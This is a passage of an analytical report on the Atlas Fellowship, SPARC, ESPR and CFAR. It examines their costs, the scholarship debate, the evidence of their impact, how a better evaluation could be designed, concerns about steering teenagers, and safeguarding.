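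These figures appear to leave out most of the scholarships. Atlas had promised fellows more than $5 million, but its end-of-2022 accounts imply it owed almost nothing. Adding the full $50,000 scholarship to total spending per fellow gives about $83,000, which is within the critic's range.

However, the scholarships may have cost Atlas less than their face value. In 2023 its income exceeded its expenses by about $450,000, yet its net assets fell from about $3.1 million to $0.8 million. The unexplained difference of about $2.7 million is probably the 2022 scholarships, which Atlas seems to have recorded late. That would be around $25,000 per fellow. Some fellows had already drawn money by then, and Atlas recorded future payments at their present value, which is lower than what it would eventually pay. The critic's figure is therefore a better estimate of what Atlas promised per fellow than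 of what it spent.

The 2023 filing is easier to use because it lists grants separately. According to Intellispect, which reproduces charities' tax filings, Atlas held three sessions for 88 students that year and gave scholarships to 99 fellows and smaller awards to 134 finalists.

| Atlas's spending in 2023 | Amount | Per student attending |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | $1,128,000 | $12,800 |
| Scholarships and other grants | $1,021,000 | $11,600 |
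| Staff | $765,000 | $8,700 |
| Office, IT, advertising and depreciation | $289,000 | $3,300 |
| Legal and accounting fees | $233,000 | $2,600 |
| Travel | $183,000 | $2,100 |
| Remainder, not itemised | $836,000 | $9,500 |
| Total | $4,456,000 | $50,600 |

Excluding the grants, Atlas spent about $39,000 per student, roughly eight to twelve times as much as SPARC. Its legal and accounting fees exceeded SPARC's entire yearly budget. Its largest expense was premises. SPARC needs a campus for less than two weeks, whereas Atlas had a large building in Berkeley. It rented out space there when it could, which brought in $364,000 and lowers the net cost to about $35,000 per student. Some of the remaining money paid for things other than the camp, such as college advising, but a funder who wanted only an eleven-day camp could have bought one for far less.

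Rumours made Atlas's spending look stranger than it was. A coffee table rumoured to have cost $10,000 cost about $2,200, according to Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone later bought it from Atlas at list price. It was still an unusual purchase for a youth program, since the table was a moving sculpture that drew patterns in sand.

Atlas kept paying scholarships after it closed. According to Impala, it paid out about $688,000 in 2024 and ended the year owing $1.6 million, nearly all of it in grants. The charity had therefore already promised most of the $2.2 million it then held.

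### Was the $50,000 scholarship worth it?

Atlas put the 2022 scholarship money in a trust, and from the age of 18 a fellow could request some of it each year for a stated purpose. Eligible expenses included tuition, textbooks, technology, professional travel and living costs during an unpaid internship. Some commenters thought that fellows could also take a lump sum and that nobody would check how they spent it. A co-founder answered that the money was for educational purposes only.

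The critics mainly argued that SPARC and ESPR attracted excellent students without paying them. The SPARC alum, whom Atlas had rejected, guessed that $25,000 would have drawn 80–90% of the same applicants, and that even $5,000 without conditions might have worked as well. Friends among the fellows had told the alum that many fellows came from families who could already pay for college. The alum compared the scholarship with a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes mosquito nets, and estimated that $50,000 given there would save more than ten lives. Another commenter feared that so much money would put off the people who were willing to work hard for little.

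Defenders replied that a few people have most of the impact, so it can be worth paying a great deal to attract one exceptional student instead of several very good ones. On this view, wealthy applicants justify a larger award, because a small one wouldn't tempt them. The older camps are evidence against the assumption that money is what attracts such students. But SPARC and ESPR had years of alumni to recommend them and only a few dozen places to fill, while Atlas was new and wanted about 100 fellows at once, many of them from outside the usual networks. A scholarship could plausibly make up for Atlas's lack of a reputation, although nobody produced application data to show that it did.

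The other defence was that the money gave fellows freedom. One researcher remembered selling dull corporate software and teaching mathematics to pay for early research, and thought $50,000 would have freed that time. A sceptic objected that a promising young person with a good project could already get a grant from an EA fund. Others answered that such grants are slow to arrive and usually require a definite plan, while a fellow could start as soon as an idea came up. Another commenter pointed out that if the purpose was freedom, it made little sense to limit the money to academic expenses, and the researcher agreed.

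One fellow had a place at Cambridge but might turn it down because of the cost, and expected to borrow about $150,000 for a top university even with the scholarship. Another could afford college without help, but said the money let them consider a gap year working abroad, which their parents probably would not have paid for. Many fellows had spent very little of the money in the first year.

The only figures on need come from a poll by Jonas Vollmer, which one fellow summarised. Of the 50–60 fellows who answered, 7 said their parents were paying for everything and 9 already had a full scholarship. Another 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or let them borrow less. The SPARC alum objected that fellows had a reason to say yes if there was any chance of more money. The poll also asked about a hypothetical full scholarship, so it can't show what the existing $50,000 had changed.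 It does suggest that more money would have made a difference to most fellows.

In its second year, the Atlas Fellowship cut the scholarship to $10,000, a fifth of the original sum. It offered up to 100 places and awarded 99 scholarships, so the smaller sum was enough to fill almost every place. This partly supports the critics, but Atlas was better known by then, and there is no comparison of the two years' applicants to show whether the strongest ones had gone elsewhere. The cut also did not reduce the cost of the camp itself. Excluding grants, Atlas spent more per student in 2023 than its total spending per student the year before.

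## How to tell whether the programs worked

Success could mean at least three things for these programs: students reason better, they take on ambitious projects, or more people work on existential risk. Atlas described its aim as intellectual and entrepreneurial development. CFAR wanted to train people in rationality so that some would work on the world's most important problems, and Open Philanthropy, Atlas's main funder, hoped for such careers. A fellow who founds a profitable company could therefore be a success for Atlas but of little interest to Open Philanthropy.

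### Better reasoning

Atlas surveyed its 111 fellows from 2022 anonymously, and more than 80% replied. Atlas reported that they gave the program 9 out of 10 for both satisfaction and likelihood of recommending it to friends. The scores were the same several months later. Atlas had also asked fellows before the program how often they used everyday techniques such as noticing confusion or adjusting their confidence in a belief. The median answer rose from about monthly to about weekly. Jonas Vollmer's impression was that the program had been fairly transformative for about 30% of fellows. Some learned mathematics or computer science faster, and some said adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time.

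The high response rate and the baseline survey make these results more useful than a feedback form on the last day. But the fellows had received a free trip and a $50,000 scholarship from the people asking the questions, and gratitude could have influenced their answers even though the survey was anonymous. The rise in technique use is also hard to interpret, because a student who has just learned the phrase "noticing confusion" may start counting something she already did. Teenagers also change a lot in a few months, so without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the change came from Atlas. Using a technique more often doesn't necessarily lead to better conclusions, and Atlas could have tested for that directly by scoring fellows' forecasts before and after the program.

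Enthusiastic survey responses have misled organisers before. SHIC ran workshops on effective altruism in schools but suspended them after too few students wanted to continue. It concluded that students had probably been less engaged than its surveys suggested, although they may also have been too busy.

CFAR ran a much more detailed study of this kind, but on adults with an average age of 27. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared participants' answers from about a week before a workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 (69%) took the second. The table gives some of the changes, measured in standard deviations. An increase of 0.3 would move an average participant to the 62nd percentile of the original group.

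| Measure | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or school | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
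| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly, while chance alone would produce about one significant improvement. However, the two largest gains were on questions where the workshop teaches people which answer is desirable, and Keys advised readers to give those less weight.

The tests of actual reasoning showed no clear change. Three of the four tested for common biases, but the sample as a whole didn't show those biases clearly enough to detect an improvement. The fourth was a puzzle with the same structure as Atlas's question about genes. Keys gave it to half of the participants before the workshop, when 34% solved it, and to the other half afterwards, when 43% did. Each half had only about 60 people, so the nine-point gap could easily be luck. In a 2012 survey, 46% of LessWrong readers had solved the same puzzle.

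Keys had no control group, because that would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. He tested some other explanations instead:

- **Ageing.** Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year at this age, far less than the 0.24 he found. People who answered after a longer gap had also not improved more than those who answered sooner.
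- **Missing answers.** For two workshops, CFAR chased people who hadn't replied until 88% had done so. The average effect there was the same as in the whole sample.
- **Timing.** People might sign up when life is going badly and then recover anyway. CFAR's staff thought participants tended to arrive at a slightly high point, but this was only an opinion.

CFAR had also run a small randomised trial in 2012, which found gains in emotional stability and in confidence about handling problems. The longitudinal study found both again, so the workshops plausibly helped people feel and work somewhat better. It remains unclear whether they improved anyone's judgement. According to Longterm Wiki, CFAR's co-founder Anna Salamon has since argued that it is easier to imitate the teaching of rationality than to develop and test techniques.

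### Ambitious projects

Vollmer set a public test for Atlas on Manifold, a prediction market site where people bet play money. In *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*, he asked whether at least 20 of about 230 fellows, or about 9%, would be working on projects "aimed at large-scale problems" on 1 October 2024. The 2022 and 2023 fellows total only about 210, so he may have included the separate Indian program.

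To count, a project needed a serious time commitment and visible recent progress, and research had to be at least as good as might be expected from an above-average MIT undergraduate. It could concern economic growth or hepatitis E vaccines as well as AI safety, and a company that solved a large problem at a profit also counted. Bringing Burkina Faso's team to the International Mathematical Olympiad for the first time fell just short of this standard, as did studying a hard subject at college to work on global problems later.

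Before the deadline, Vollmer estimated the number at "somewhere around 2–7", or 1–3% of fellows, though he had not tried hard to count. The available sources do not record how the market resolved. Vollmer was also the market's judge and reserved the right to bet, but he promised to decide on the merits and invited objections.

Even a final count would have come early, because many fellows were still at school or college at the deadline, about two years after the first session and little more than a year after the last summer. The rules also excluded any project that a fellow had already finished. A low count would show that Atlas hadn't produced quick results on the scale Vollmer had in mind, but it couldn't show what fellows will do in their twenties.

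Some supporters may regret an ambitious project. *Will an Atlas Fellow launch an AGI startup worth >$1 million* asked whether, by 2030, a fellow would co-found a company that says it is trying to build human-level AI. In 2024 bettors gave this a 92% chance. People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction might count such a company as harm.

Vollmer's closing letter of November 2023, published by the Atlas Fellowship, gave three reasons for stopping:

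1. He had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, and funders were no longer likely to support that.
2. The program had helped talented students pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped".
3. AI was advancing quickly, and he and other staff thought they would have more impact by working on its safety.

The second reason deserves more weight than the satisfaction scores, since a founder writing to students, parents and donors has little reason to understate the results. But it compares Atlas with Vollmer's high hopes, and the letter doesn't suggest that the program would have closed because of its results alone. The letter mentions a thorough evaluation of Atlas's impact but gives no figures.

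### Careers and existential risk

For its impact report, CFAR (2017) surveyed its alumni to find those who were on a high-impact path, had substantially improved on their earlier path, and owed the change in significant part to CFAR. It found 159 such people among 894 alumni, or 18%.

About half of the alumni never answered, so CFAR probably missed some cases. But its staff were judging their own program, sometimes by a low standard. The 159 included 32 people whose main contribution was donations ($5,000 could be enough to qualify) and 28 who had taken steps towards technical AI safety work but had no job or track record in it. Another 13 had worked with CFAR, SPARC or ESPR.

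CFAR interviewed alumni about what they would have done without it and profiled 22 whose impact seemed especially high. It left out five others because CFAR seemed to have had little effect on their paths. All 12 profiled alumni who worked on AI safety had known about the subject before they came, and it was already a major focus for eight of them.

The workshops could still have made a difference to such people. In one case study that CFAR (2017) published separately, a researcher had already collaborated with MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit, but couldn't bring herself to leave her doctoral program for a job there. After a workshop, she talked it through with a CFAR staff member, using Goal Factoring among other techniques, realised she could fix the things that put her off, and took the job. This is a believable account of how a workshop can change a career, but CFAR chose the case because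 it went well.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about what had influenced them. Most were already involved in or interested in work to improve the long-term future. They rated 34 organisations, authors and discussion groups on a scale from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed CFAR in a second tier of influence with OpenAI and LessWrong. The top tier included the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and university EA groups. Respondents were also more likely to report negative feelings or effects for items associated with rationalist ideas than for the others.

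CFAR was one of many influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, where no item received more than 10% of the total points. When respondents named the most important factors in their own words, about half of the answers had no clear link to effective altruism, and some people credited their families. But Open Philanthropy invited people it thought promising and could see who had written each answer, so the responses were mostly success stories and included very few people whom these organisations had put off. Most of the influence recorded dates from about 2015 to 2018, before Atlas existed.

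The evidence on SPARC and ESPR is mostly anecdotal. ESPR reports almost 400 alumni across its team's camps, the vast majority still at university or younger. It says they compose music, found start-ups, research AI and prove theorems, but not how many do each. Two EA Forum users gave accounts based on the people they happened to know. In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), Buck Shlegeris wrote that he knew "a decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni working directly on leading EA causes. The other user couldn't think of anyone in the UK or the European Union who had attended the camps and now worked full-time on effective altruism.

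A list of prominent alumni would not show that a camp worked, because these camps choose students who have already won competitions or started projects. If one in ten of the students a camp admits would publish notable research or found a company without attending, a camp with 400 alumni would have about 40 success stories even if it had taught them nothing.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

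Atlas could have run a much better test, because it had a record of its finalists, who had almost won a place. Applicants just above and just below the line should be similar in talent and ambition, so a later difference between them would be better evidence of the program's effect. An evaluator could proceed like this:

1. Save the final scores and pick the applicants closest to the line on each side.
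2. Contact both groups after two years and again after five, with the same questions and equal persistence.
3. Ask judges who don't know which applicants attended to decide whose projects count as ambitious.
4. Compare the two rates.

Group size is the main difficulty. Take an invented example in which 10 of 100 fellows and 5 of 100 near misses are working on an ambitious project. The rates are 10% and 5%, a difference of 5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by luck, is

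√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +12 points, so the result is compatible with no effect even though fellows did twice as well in this example. An evaluator would need roughly 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Atlas had about 230 fellows in total, and SPARC would need 14 years to teach 430 students.

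A small program should therefore also measure outcomes it can score for every student, such as forecast accuracy or hours spent on their own projects. It could also pool its results with those of similar camps.

The comparison between fellows and finalists has other weaknesses. Atlas gave finalists money and a free book, so it had some influence on them too. Some finalists may have gone to SPARC or ESPR instead, so the test might partly compare Atlas with those camps. That might be more useful to a funder choosing between them. The fellows would also still be slightly stronger applicants on average, unless Atlas filled the last few places by lottery. CFAR rejected random admission for its 2015 study because it would have had to turn away willing people, but a free camp with more good applicants than places has to do that anyway.

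### Influence on teenagers

Some people object to steering teenagers towards a movement's views at all, so they would not count more alumni in its favoured careers as a success. Open Philanthropy said it hoped SPARC would interest gifted students in effective altruism. By contrast, the Atlas Fellowship said it did not select for value alignment or aim to change career plans. It wanted instructors who would help students clarify their own values rather than try to change them.

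These positions are compatible, since a funder can hope for a result that the staff don't pursue. But Atlas wasn't neutral about which problems matter. It said its staff wanted to address large-scale issues such as AI risk and future pandemics, and that it aimed to "transmit a culture" of scientific inquiry and global ambition. One fellow from Singapore said its material on advanced AI inspired him to help write a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems. Career statistics can't show whether a choice like his was well informed or the result of persuasion over eleven days.

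Shlegeris argued that EA groups had been too pessimistic about high school students. He thought that earlier attempts to reach them had been brief and poorly targeted, and that students who hear the ideas sooner can choose their degrees accordingly. He credited many of his points to Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area. One advantage he listed was that younger people might be easier to "convert" because they have lower standards for who seems knowledgeable, which is what critics of such camps worry about. Several readers objected to the word "convert", and one thought it especially dangerous given the cults and near-cults that had arisen in communities close to EA.

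He also warned that students might feel alienated from ordinary society, lose interest in hobbies such as mathematics for fun, or become disoriented by thinking about AI risk. He was more worried about the rationalist community than about EA, because it sometimes "really messed people up". Other readers added that parents might object, and that good students are used to pleasing authority figures and may endorse views they don't hold strongly. If so, an organiser could overestimate how strongly students hold those views, especially in a survey.

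Most people who stayed in the field were glad they encountered its ideas early or wished they had. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered EA or related ideas at 20 on average, but thought 16 would have been best for them. Many wished they had known about the ideas before choosing a degree. Only five, about 3% of those who answered, would have preferred a later introduction. But the survey probably missed people who encountered the ideas as teenagers and then left, perhaps with regrets, so it is better evidence that some teenagers benefit than that few are harmed.

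### Safeguarding

The best-documented safeguarding failure involves CFAR and ESPR. In 2018 a member of the rationalist community faced allegations of sexual harassment and manipulation. According to *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR dissolved the volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni that September because the council had made poor decisions in the case. CFAR's director apologised and accepted that any lack of resources or oversight was CFAR's fault. He published a fuller account in March 2019.

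Citing that account, a reader told Shlegeris that ESPR had failed to protect its students from the accused. The reader did not describe harm to a particular student, but saw the case as a strong reason against more outreach to teenagers unless organisers could show they had learned from it. Another critic called CFAR's final account candid but complained that the first statement had left out the accused person's earlier work for CFAR, friendships with its staff, and the events at ESPR.

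ESPR has had a new director and a separate legal entity since 2019, so the case is weak evidence about its current practice. It now accepts nobody under 16, a limit it attributes to its venue. A team member meets every minor at the airport, and some staff are certified in first aid and crisis intervention. These measures deal with travel and emergencies, but ESPR's *FAQ* doesn't mention background checks or explain how a student can report a member of staff.

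The available sources describe no safeguarding procedures at SPARC or Atlas, although Atlas accepted students as young as 13 in its second year. Both may well have had them, but a parent or funder would need to ask who checks the staff, whether an adult may be alone with a student, and whom a student can call outside the organisation.
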